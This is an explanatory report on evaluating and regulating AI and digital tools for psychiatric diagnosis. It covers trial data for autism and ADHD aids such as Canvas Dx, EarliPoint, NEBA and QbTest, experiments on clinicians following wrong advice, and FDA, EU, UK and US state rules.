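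Suppose a worker has 100 hours for 90-minute diagnostic interviews, enough for 66 people, and one person in ten has depression. Interviewing people at random will find about seven people with depression, while interviewing only people the model flagged will find about 20. The model still wrongly flags 180 of every 1,000 people, but most of them lose only some time. This is a strong case for using a tool to decide whom to see first.

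By the same arithmetic, the PHQ-9 does better, leading the worker to about 27 depressed people in the same 66 interviews. A shortage of clinicians is therefore a reason to use the cheapest adequate tool, which for depression may be a paper questionnaire. The case for machine learning is stronger where people cannot read the form or are unlikely to answer it honestly, or where no short questionnaire works well.

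A tool that replaces the interview altogether is harder to defend. If one in ten of the people tested had depression, more than two thirds of those it labelled as depressed would not be. This might be acceptable if the only treatment were a guided self-help course, which is fairly safe and, the therapy trials suggest, does not need an exact diagnosis. *Internet-delivered transdiagnostic psychological treatments for individuals with depression, anxiety or both* (2024) lists shorter assessment among the advantages of such courses. The same error rate would be indefensible if the treatment were an antipsychotic, and if there were no treatment, patients would get only a label from the tool.

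Developers have also done the least testing where this argument is strongest. Of the 196 suicide and self-harm models and external tests that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed, only 12 came from outside North America, Europe and Australia, and 26 of the 29 external tests used American data. A health service with few clinicians would have to check the tool on its own patients before relying on it, and would need some of those clinicians to make the diagnoses for that check.

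## Trying the tool in real clinics

A model can pass its external tests and have a positive calculated net benefit without improving anyone's care. Clinicians may ignore its results or trust them too much, and patients may not supply the data it needs. To find out whether the tool improves care, researchers have to try it in clinics, usually in stages.

### Four stages of testing

In silent running, researchers run the tool on every eligible patient, but nobody treating those patients sees the results. Researchers later compare the hidden results with the clinicians' diagnoses, which the tool cannot have influenced. This stage also shows how often the tool lacks the data it needs. If 30 out of 100 families never finish its questionnaire, it can help at most 70 of them. Researchers need a plan for responding when a hidden result suggests that someone is in danger. Silent running cannot show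 what clinicians would do with the results.

In a small supervised trial, a few clinicians see the tool's results while someone checks every case. The trial can reveal that a clinician reads "no result" as "not autistic", or that the software adds ten minutes to each appointment. It is too small to measure accuracy or rule out rare harm. If 60 patients are tested without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%.

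Researchers can then compare clinicians who have the tool with those who do not. In the cheapest version, clinicians diagnose the same written or recorded cases with and without it. This tests whether the tool improves their decisions, which its accuracy alone cannot show. However, these decisions do not affect patients' care.

A randomised trial with patient outcomes assigns patients, clinicians or whole clinics at random to use the tool or do without it, then measures how the patients fare. If individual patients are assigned, a psychiatrist who learns from the tool's results may treat the comparison patients differently too. Assigning whole clinics avoids this problem but requires more patients, because people at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

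### What researchers have to report

Four guidelines list what a published study should report. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that build or test a prediction model, and STARD-AI (2025) covers studies that compare an AI tool's diagnoses with a reference standard. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early trials with real patients, and CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials.

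| Kind of study | Guideline | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model or testing it on existing data | TRIPOD+AI | Where the data came from, the sample size, missing data, the full model, performance in key groups |
| Measuring accuracy, including silent running | STARD-AI | How patients entered the study, the data used for training and testing, the cut-offs, inconclusive results |
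| Small supervised trial | DECIDE-AI | Who used the tool and with what training, when they departed from its advice and why, errors, changes made to the tool during the trial |
| Randomised trial | CONSORT-AI | The version tested, how staff handled poor-quality inputs, how the output entered into decisions, an analysis of errors |

Researchers who compare clinicians with and without the tool can follow STARD-AI to report accuracy results, and CONSORT-AI if they assigned clinicians or patients at random. This report covers no guideline specifically for such comparisons.

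These checklists reveal a study's weaknesses but don't prevent them. A study of 20 patients can report every item and still be too small to be useful.

Fernandes, Dahlgreen and colleagues (2026), in *Why high-performing psychiatric machine learning models often fail…*, propose that psychiatric journals limit what a paper may claim according to how its model was tested. A paper with only internal validation could draw only exploratory conclusions. Claiming that a model generalises to related settings would require testing it on separate sites, later periods or new participants. Claiming that it can support clinical decisions would require external validation in a truly independent setting. They also want researchers to finalise the model and the evaluation plan before opening the test data, and to report calibration.

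Editors could easily apply the rule, and it would have required softer abstracts for many of the studies described so far. However, its top level is too lenient, because external validation can show that a tool is accurate in a new hospital but not that clinicians make better decisions with it. Fernandes and colleagues warn that clinicians may ignore a well-calibrated model if they distrust it, if it disrupts their work or if its risk estimates do not correspond to any treatment. A claim that a tool helps clinicians should therefore require a comparison with clinicians who do not have it, and a claim that it helps patients should require a randomised trial.

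### Canvas Dx and the children it did not answer for

Canvas Dx, from the American company Cognoa, is one of the most thoroughly tested tools in the field. It helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent or clinician. A parent answers questions on a phone for about five minutes and uploads two short home videos. Trained analysts watch the videos and record what the child does, and the clinician answers questions for about ten minutes. The software combines this information using gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees that each correct the errors of those before them. According to Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid* (2021), which reproduces the US regulator's summary, the output is a number from 1 to 6. The result is positive above an upper threshold and negative below a lower one, and the device gives no result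 in between.

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) describes the main trial, which ran at 14 American sites. Families and clinicians were not shown the device's results. A specialist examined each child using the DSM criteria. A second specialist then reviewed the child's history and a video of the examination, in which the examiner avoided stating any conclusion. If the two disagreed, a third decided. This is a much better reference standard than a billing code or a questionnaire.

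Of the 711 children enrolled, 126 dropped out before their families and clinicians had supplied all the information the device needs. Another 160 did not complete the specialist's evaluation, many of them because the COVID-19 pandemic closed nine of the sites. That left 425 children.

| Device's result | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
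| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The published accuracy figures leave out the 290 children in the third row. The other 135 included 64 autistic children, and the device flagged 63 of them, a sensitivity of 98.4%. It cleared 56 of the 71 who were not autistic, a specificity of 78.9%. Of the 78 children it flagged, 63 were autistic, a positive predictive value of 81%. Only one of the 57 children it cleared was autistic.

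But the trial included 122 autistic children, and the device recognised 63 of them (52%). Nearly all the others got no result. A parent who reads "98.4% sensitivity" might expect the device to recognise an autistic child almost every time.

How to count the missing results depends on what the clinician does next. If every child without a result is referred to a specialist, only one autistic child goes undetected, but 247 of the 303 children who are not autistic receive either a false positive or a referral. If clinicians treated a missing result as negative, they would miss 59 of the 122 autistic children.

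Megerian and colleagues write that if the device could not abstain, its sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and its specificity to 18.5%. These figures are too low because they count all 290 missing results as errors, and a device that had to answer would get some of those children right. Its sensitivity would be between 52% and 99%, but the published table doesn't contain enough information to narrow that range.

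They also report that 91% of the children without a result had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder. This does not show that the device tended to abstain on more complicated children, because the count includes autism, and about 91% of all 425 children had autism or another developmental or behavioural condition. Age made a clearer difference, since the device gave a result to 38% of children under four and 18% of older ones.

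In the trial, 29% of the children were autistic and the device's positive predictive value was 81%. That value would be lower in a clinic where autism is rarer, a limit that *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised psychiatric products, also raises. If a clinic tested 1,000 children, 100 of them autistic, and the device performed as it did in the trial, it would give a positive result to about 52 autistic children and 45 others, for a positive predictive value of 54%.

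In the trial, for example, positive results were right for 51 of 58 boys but only 12 of 20 girls, mostly because a smaller share of the girls who got a result were autistic (13 of 45, compared with 51 of 90 boys). The device's specificity was not very different, at 82% for boys and 75% for girls.

### Canvas Dx in ordinary clinics

*An analysis of the real world performance of an artificial intelligence based autism diagnostic* (Salomon, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) examines the first 254 completed prescriptions of the device. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) follows 80 children assessed by seven primary care doctors in Missouri. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports on the device's use with 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington,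 DC.

| Study | Children | Share autistic | Got a result | Results that matched the diagnosis | Autistic children identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megerian and colleagues (trial) | 425 | 29% | 32% | 119 of 135 | 63 of 122 |
| Salomon and colleagues | 254 | 55% | 63% | 150 of 160 | 110 of 139 |
| Sohl and colleagues | 80 | 60% | 53% | 42 of 42 | 40 of 48 |
| Resnik and colleagues | 28 | 68% | 79% | 20 of 22 | 16 of 19 |

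The device gave a result for a far larger share of children in these clinics than in the trial. The clinics had a higher proportion of autistic children, who were more likely to get a result. Cognoa has also adjusted the thresholds since the Missouri study so that more children get a result, and it can make further changes under a plan that the FDA (2025) cleared without requiring a new clinical trial.

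Each of the later studies has a weaker reference standard than the trial. Salomon and colleagues relied on specialists who did not know the device's result but judged each child from the same questionnaires and videos that the device had used. If a parent's answers were misleading, the specialists and the software could have agreed on a wrong diagnosis. The specialists' diagnoses were also doubtful for some of the children who were harder to diagnose. Among 39 children for whom the device gave no result and whose own clinician's diagnosis was known, the clinician and the specialists disagreed about nine. Cognoa employed two of the four researchers, and a third co-founded the company.

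In the Missouri study, the clinicians saw the device's result before they made the diagnosis that served as the reference standard. Their diagnosis agreed with the device in all 42 cases, which could mean that it was always right or that they deferred to it. The device gave only two negative results, so the reported specificity of 100% has a 95% interval from 34% to 100%. There were 32 children who were not autistic, so the device mostly confirmed autism and rarely ruled it out.

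The study in Washington included too few children who were not autistic to give a precise estimate of how often the device correctly rules out autism. The device ruled it out in four of the five who got a result (95% confidence interval 38% to 96%).

Sohl and colleagues also report that children received an autism diagnosis 39 days after joining the study on average, while nearby specialist centres had median waits of 180 to 264 days. The device may have had little to do with this difference. The seven doctors had already trained to diagnose autism in primary care, using a 20-minute observation of the child, so their patients could have avoided the specialist queue without the software. Nobody measured how long children waited when the same doctors worked without it.

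The doctors' opinions were mixed. They took about six minutes to answer their part of the device's questions, and five of the seven agreed that the device fitted their work. Only three agreed that it saved time in the whole diagnostic process, while two were unsure and two disagreed. Six named technology as a barrier, and four were unlikely to recommend the device in place of further observation for every child who got no result.

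### The case for abstaining

Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. A toddler the device wrongly clears may miss early therapy, and one it wrongly diagnoses may receive therapy for the wrong condition while a language disorder goes untreated. When the device gives no result, the clinician can order more assessment, as an unsure clinician would anyway, if the clinic has somewhere to send the child.

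Salomon and colleagues provide the best evidence that these children are harder to classify. With the device's original thresholds, 160 of the 254 children (63%) got a result, and 150 of those results (94%) were right. Recalculating with looser thresholds gave results for 45 more children, raising the share to 81%, but only 29 of the additional results (64%) were right. Thresholds strict enough to remove every error would have left about four fifths of the children without a result.

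Before the trial, the developers and the regulator agreed on minimum standards of a positive predictive value above 65% and a negative predictive value above 85%. Megerian and colleagues then tuned the thresholds to satisfy both. The standards set no minimum share of children who must get a result, although the trial had to measure that share. A device that gave a result for one child in ten could therefore meet them.

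Abstaining also has drawbacks. Families without a result have spent time on forms and videos and still need an appointment. Disabled World's account of the 2021 authorisation lists a missing result among the device's risks because it can delay the diagnosis. If a specialist clinic had used the device on the 425 children in the trial and still seen everyone without a result, its queue would have shrunk by at most 32%. The remaining children would also have been the harder ones, who take longer to assess.

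When a diagnostic tool may not give a result for everyone, developers should report how often it gives one, how often its results are right, and what share of all the people with the disorder it detects. Cognoa's published papers contain the data for all three, but their headline figures are usually the accuracy among children who got a result.

### EarliPoint and children the experts were unsure about

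EarliPoint, from EarliTec Diagnostics, records where a young child looks while watching videos of social scenes. Its software compares this pattern with those of autistic and other children, so it depends less on a parent's or clinician's description. Like Canvas Dx, it was tested in a trial where experts diagnosed the children without seeing its results. *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023) reports the trial, which enrolled 499 children aged 16 to 30 months at six American specialist centres. The eye tracker worked for 475 of them. The test correctly identified 157 of the 221 autistic children (a sensitivity of 71.0%) and was correctly negative for 205 of the 254 others (a specificity of 80.7%).

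The experts were sure of their diagnosis for only 335 of the 475 children. For those 335, the device had a sensitivity of 78.0% and a specificity of 85.4%. The FDA (2025) clearance summary gives the counts behind the results for both the full group and these 335, and subtracting one set of counts from the other shows how the device did on the remaining 140.

| Children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
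|---|---|---|
| All 475 | 157 of 221 (71%) | 205 of 254 (81%) |
| Experts sure (335) | 117 of 150 (78%) | 158 of 185 (85%) |
| Experts unsure (140) | 40 of 71 (56%) | 47 of 69 (68%) |

A balanced accuracy of 62% is poor, although some of the device's apparent errors may have been the experts' errors. The experts' diagnoses, against which the device is tested, are least reliable for the children about whom a clinician would most want a second opinion. Diagnosing the 140 children again after two or three years would show whether the device or the experts had been right more often.

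A March 2026 clearance extended EarliPoint to children up to 95 months old and added a borderline result, which works like abstaining. According to Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), which reproduces the regulator's summary, a child who scores just above the cut-off for autism is now borderline instead of negative. For the younger children, reported sensitivity rose from 78.0% to 84.8% because 12 autistic children previously classed as negative became borderline and were no longer counted. The device still flagged the same 117 autistic children.

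The new trial included 589 children aged 31 months or more. The regulator's analysis left out 112 children whose experts were unsure of the diagnosis, and the main sensitivity and specificity figures also left out 108 with borderline results.

| Children of 31 months and over, experts sure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out borderline results | 155 of 201 (77%) | 132 of 168 (79%) |
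| Counting borderline as negative | 155 of 244 (64%) | 197 of 233 (85%) |

The device gave a clear answer that matched a confident expert's diagnosis for 287 of the 589 children (49%). A negative result was not very reassuring, because 46 of the 178 children who got one (26%) were autistic. A borderline result gives some information, since 40% of the children who got one were autistic, compared with 81% of those with a positive result, but the clinician still has to do the full assessment.

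### When the advice is wrong

Trials that hide a tool's results from clinicians cannot measure the harm its mistakes would cause, because no clinician acts on them. Several experiments have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice about written cases, so that no patient was at risk.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants to choose treatments for fictional patients with depression, in some cases with a recommendation they believed came from a machine-learning model. Overall, the recommendations did not make the clinicians' choices agree more often with those of expert psychopharmacologists. Clinicians made significantly worse choices when given a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation than when they decided alone. An explanation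 can make bad advice more convincing, so adding one does not by itself make a tool safe.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested 438 clinicians and 516 other people on fictional calls to a crisis line about men in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, the men's race and religion made no significant difference to these decisions. When a deliberately biased model recommended calling the police for Black or Muslim men, participants sent the police more often for those men. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without saying what to do, the decisions stayed fair, which suggests that the wording of an output can matter as much as its accuracy.

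Neither experiment involved diagnosing a psychiatric disorder, but studies of diagnosis elsewhere in medicine suggest the same. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute breathing failure. Without a model's advice, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Accurate advice raised this by about 3 percentage points, and advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by about 11 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased model had used did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

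Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some of which were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Psychiatrists may be even easier to sway because they have no image to check the advice against, but they also hear the patient's own account, and studies of radiologists can't settle which matters more.

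The average can hide the harm, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a clinician diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly, a tool diagnoses 85 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the clinician adopts the tool's answer half the time. This corrects about 11 of the clinician's mistakes and introduces about 6 new ones, so accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. Now suppose the tool diagnoses only 60 of 100 patients correctly at another hospital, where the clinicians are just as accurate and adopt its answers just as often. This corrects 7 or 8 mistakes and introduces 15, so accuracy falls to about 68%. Without local testing, the clinicians would have no warning of this drop.

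If clinicians in a trial record their own diagnosis before they see the tool's, researchers can count how often the tool led them to correct a wrong diagnosis and how often it led them to abandon a correct one. Recording a diagnosis first may also make clinicians less likely to defer to the tool, which would be a reason to build this step into the software.

### An EEG aid for ADHD

The NEBA system, which the FDA authorised in 2013, is meant to improve clinicians' diagnosis of ADHD in people aged 6 to 17. It uses a 15- to 20-minute EEG recording to calculate the ratio of slow theta waves to faster beta waves, which earlier studies had found to be higher on average in people with ADHD. It compares this ratio with cut-offs, a much simpler method than that of Canvas Dx, and the clinician uses it after an ordinary assessment.

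Snyder, Rugino and colleagues (2015), in *Integration of an EEG biomarker with a clinician's ADHD evaluation*, tested the biomarker on 275 children and adolescents at 13 sites. Clinicians diagnosed ADHD in 209 of them, but a panel of specialists judged that 93 of the 209 probably did not have it. The clinicians' diagnoses matched the panel's for 61% of the patients, and the researchers calculated that adding the EEG result would have raised this to 88%. The lead researcher worked for the biomarker's maker. The 88% came from a rule for combining the clinician's diagnosis with the EEG result, so it does not show what clinicians would have decided after seeing that result. The experiments on wrong advice give good reason to expect a difference.

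In *Practice advisory: The utility of EEG theta/beta power ratio in ADHD diagnosis* (Gloss, Varma and colleagues, 2016), the American Academy of Neurology recommended that, outside research, clinicians should not use the ratio to confirm ADHD or to justify further testing. In two strong studies, the ratio combined with the amount of beta activity at the front of the head correctly classified 166 of 185 participants. The Academy judged this insufficiently accurate because there were too many false positives and misdiagnosis could do significant harm. It also concluded that nobody knew whether adding the EEG to an ordinary examination made a diagnosis more certain.

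*A Decade of EEG Theta/Beta Ratio Research in ADHD* (Arns, Conners and Kraemer, 2013) found that the difference in theta/beta ratio between children with and without ADHD was smaller in newer studies, mainly because healthy children's ratios were higher than before. It concluded that the ratio was not a reliable diagnostic measure.

The neurologists' objection points to a missing study, a trial in which clinicians are randomly assigned to see the EEG result or not. The objection does not prove that NEBA makes diagnoses worse.

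### QbTest, a randomised trial of usefulness

QbTest, another aid for ADHD, has had that kind of trial, though it is a computerised test and not a model trained on data from diagnosed patients. For about 15 to 20 minutes, the child presses a button when certain shapes appear on a screen, while a camera tracks a marker on the child's head. The test report compares the child's attention, impulsivity and activity with those of other children of the same age and sex.

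For *The impact of a computerised test of attention and activity (QbTest) on diagnostic decision-making*, Hollis, Hall and colleagues (2018) recruited 250 children and adolescents aged 6 to 17 at ten clinics in England. All of them took the test. Clinicians received the report straight away for 123 and did not receive it for the other 127. Because both groups took the test, any difference between them came from the report and not from the extra appointment.

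| Outcome | With the report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a decision on ADHD within six months | 76% | 50% |
| Length of appointments | 15% shorter | (comparison) |
| Diagnostic accuracy | No significant difference | (comparison) |

For every four children, the report led to about one extra decision within six months. Clinicians were also more confident in their decisions and seemed more likely to rule out ADHD, although that last result was less certain. The trial found no difference in accuracy, which suggests that clinicians reached decisions sooner without making more mistakes. With 250 children, though, it could have missed a modest difference.

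A tool can evidently be useful without making diagnoses more accurate. Where tens of thousands are waiting, shorter appointments and earlier decisions help children, including those who learn that they do not have ADHD and can look for another explanation. A study that measured only QbTest's sensitivity and specificity would have missed these benefits. The trial does not show that children were better off as a result, since that depends on what follows the decision, and an earlier diagnosis does little good if the child then waits a year for treatment.

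Trials that measure patients' recovery need far more participants than the QbTest trial did. That trial measured clinicians' decisions, which the test report affects directly. Suppose a tool leads 20 more patients in every 100 to effective treatment, and treatment produces a large improvement in about one in six of them, as in the psychotherapy trials. About three more patients in 100 would then improve, say 33% instead of 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group, and more to allow for dropouts or for assigning whole clinics to each group.

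## Regulating the tools and watching them after release

Few makers will run a trial with thousands of patients before they sell a tool, so regulators usually decide on less evidence. How much they require depends on the tool's intended use, which is the maker's statement of who will use it, on whom and for which decision. Two products built on the same model can face very different rules if their makers state different intended uses.

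### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing a disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, the exemption has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
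- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement. Psychologists, nurses and clinical social workers count as professionals, as well as doctors.
- The professional can check the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

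Most of the FDA's examples come from other parts of medicine. The table applies its rules to psychiatric tools.

| Tool | Probably a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a psychiatrist a list of possible diagnoses from the symptoms in the notes, with reasons | No | The psychiatrist can check the reasoning |
| Gives the same list without disclosing its inputs or how the developer tested it | Yes | The psychiatrist cannot check the reasoning |
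| Gives the same list to the patient | Yes | The exemption covers only tools for professionals |
| Detects depression from a voice recording, EEG or brain scan | Yes | It analyses a signal or an image |
| Warns staff that a patient is in immediate danger of suicide | Yes | Staff have no time to check the reasoning |

The voice row follows closely from an FDA example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough or a recited sentence. The second row resembles the FDA's only example about depression, which is software that ranks treatments for a professional. That software is a device only because it does not provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. With better documentation, the same software could no longer be regulated as a device.

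The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a professional a single diagnosis, provided that the alternatives are highly improbable and the professional reviews the result. In psychiatry, the alternatives will seldom be that improbable. Clinicians who assessed the same patient in the DSM-5 field trials often disagreed about major depression, so a tool that offered only "depression" would usually leave out plausible alternatives.

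The exemption relies on clinicians checking the software's reasoning. The guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion too readily. Software satisfies the fourth condition by giving its reasons, but the experiment on antidepressant choices suggests that clinicians may still miss its mistakes.

The FDA published this guidance on January 6, 2026 and a slightly corrected version on January 29. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger write that the agency had not asked for public comments, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. The next day, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

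### Wellness apps

Under its *General Wellness* guidance (2026), the FDA also does not intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy life. A maker may claim that an app tracks sleep, work and exercise, and that this may help people live well with anxiety. But if the maker claims that an app treats an anxiety disorder, or that a computer game diagnoses autism, the product is a medical device.

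A wellness app may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold. If a watch maker has a model that detects depression from sleep and movement, a message that the wearer's sleep has changed and a doctor's advice might help could fall under the FDA's wellness policy, but a message that the wearer's sleep pattern suggests depression could not. The model would make the same errors in both cases, but the maker would have to show the FDA how often they occur only for the second message.

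The wording affects the harm, since a vague suggestion is less likely to make someone start treatment or adopt a label. But a person who gets no message may still feel reassured. The FDA points out that falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or works, and most mental health apps on sale are wellness apps that it has not reviewed.

General-purpose chatbots fit this system badly. Someone can describe their symptoms to one and get a likely diagnosis, even though its developer sells it for general tasks such as writing and coding. The FDA's advisory meeting on AI and mental health in November 2025 covered only products that their makers intend for medical use, which excluded these chatbots.

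### What the FDA has authorised

At that meeting the agency's Jay Gupta described the few digital aids to psychiatric diagnosis on the American market, which fell into two types, according to the transcript, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Computerised attention tests measure symptoms related to ADHD but do not indicate whether a child has it. The two autism diagnosis aids then on the market, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint, estimate whether a child may be autistic. Gupta did not mention NEBA, the EEG aid for ADHD, which was authorised earlier.

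Canvas Dx was the first device of its kind. Such devices go into the highest risk class by default, which requires the most demanding form of approval. A maker can instead ask for a "De Novo" review, in which the FDA may create a lower class with its own safeguards. Cognoa, the maker of Canvas Dx, requested this review in November 2020, and the FDA granted it marketing authorization in June 2021. Later makers can use the simpler 510(k) route, which requires showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. EarliPoint is in the same class as Canvas Dx, even though it measures gaze and Canvas Dx uses questionnaires and videos.

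The class has four "special controls", published in the Federal Register (2022):

- The maker must test the device in patients against a reference method of diagnosis and report its sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values.
- The maker must test the software, describe its algorithms in detail and assess its cybersecurity.
- The maker must show that the people who will use the device can do so correctly.
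- The label must explain each output, how the maker chose the cut-offs and what harm might occur, and must state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

The controls set no minimum accuracy and no minimum share of children who must get a result. They also require no study after release, although the FDA can include such a requirement when it creates a class. A buyer therefore can't tell from the class alone how well a device works and has to read the trial.

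The FDA's public list of authorised devices that use AI had 1,614 entries after the September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Very few are for psychiatric diagnosis. An authorised device may be missing from the list, because the agency adds a device only after publishing its decision summary. The agency has also said it wants to identify products that use language models, and it asks makers to mention them in their summaries, according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. As of November 2025, it had authorised no generative AI device for mental health. Its latest decision on an autism aid, EarliPoint, came on March 5, 2026, five months after the application, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

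### The November 2025 meeting

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical chatbot, based on a language model, that doctors would prescribe as therapy for adults with major depression. It then asked about three extensions: selling the chatbot without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, letting it diagnose and treat depression with no clinician involved, and letting it do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

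The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records agreement that the second extension was much riskier than the first, and the third the riskiest. A diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidality, and the committee thought current AI could not do these reliably. Before any such product went on sale, members wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, validated ways of ruling out other conditions, extensive randomised trials, and a way for the software to stop or call for help when it was unsure. For several conditions, they also wanted validated biological or behavioural markers and years of research.

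The transcript shows more disagreement than the minutes. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist, thought a randomised trial showing that the software diagnosed as well as people would probably be enough. Ho also thought diagnosis might be easier to assess than treatment. The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman objected that depression has no biomarker and no sure way to establish who has it. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, responded that voice now counts as a biomarker and wanted such a marker instead of text alone. Rariy cited the close agreement with clinicians that a company had reported that morning. Goodman's research combines facial expression, speech and activity data from people with bipolar depression. The results are encouraging, but Goodman did not think even that combination could yet diagnose accurately.

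Goodman made the stronger case in this exchange. The chief executive of Kintsugi, the voice company at the hearing, told the committee that it had validated its software against structured interviews, but its large published test used PHQ-9 scores as the reference standard. The natural way to measure agreement with clinicians is also to have the software and the clinicians separately assess the same group of typical patients, rather than to run a randomised trial. A randomised trial is needed to test whether people who get the software's diagnosis end up better off.

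Jessica Jackson, a psychologist, pointed out that counsellors with a master's degree already diagnose depression without ruling out medical causes, though they usually work alongside a doctor. Jackson thought a device could copy this arrangement by including several layers of assessment. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, worried that wealthy people would see clinicians while everyone else was sent to bots.

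Members of the public disagreed more sharply. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, argued existing rules cover the main risks of low-risk wellness products. Jeffrey Cooper, who runs a software company, asked for faster and more predictable reviews for small firms. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that the 510(k) route is inappropriate for these products and that makers should have to run randomised trials. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted makers to show before approval how their model's behaviour might drift.

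The committee only advises the FDA. The last step in its published record is an FDA comment period that ran until December 8, 2025, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025). The January guidances that followed do not set out what evidence an autonomous diagnostic chatbot would need. At the end of June 2026 the committee's page on the FDA website listed no later meeting.

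### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or prognosis, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. A model that forecasts psychosis is therefore a medical device. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Since missing a suicidal patient can be fatal, the class may depend on whether the maker intends the tool for people in crisis. An independent organisation, called a notified body, has to check products in all three classes. The regulation has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

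The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Makers must manage the quality of their training data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The Act does not forbid AI systems to diagnose mental disorders, but it bans AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore could not use a voice tool to look for low mood in staff, even as part of a wellness scheme.

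As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed changing device law so that most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Makers should check the current text of both laws before relying on these dates.

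In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under this guidance, whether a tool is regulated depends on its purpose and on what the software does. Diagnosing a mental health condition is a medical purpose, but a tool that only stores or displays information may still fall outside the rules. A digital copy of a paper questionnaire is therefore less likely to be regulated than a model that interprets the answers. Great Britain still uses an older classification system that lets makers certify some software themselves, but software that supplies the diagnosis, or the decisive information for it, is more likely to need an outside check.

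### State laws in the United States

States regulate who may practise a profession, so they can restrict AI in a way the FDA cannot. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, and bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, with AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company that sold Illinois residents a diagnosis from a chatbot alone would break the law and could be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

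The act also limits professionals' use of AI. They may use it for administration and support such as keeping notes, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states could cover software that listens to a session for signs of depression, even if a psychologist makes the diagnosis. The act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so its effect on psychiatrists is less clear.

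Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. The law doesn't single out diagnosis, but diagnosing a disorder would normally count. Utah's law from the same year doesn't prohibit diagnosis, but it requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

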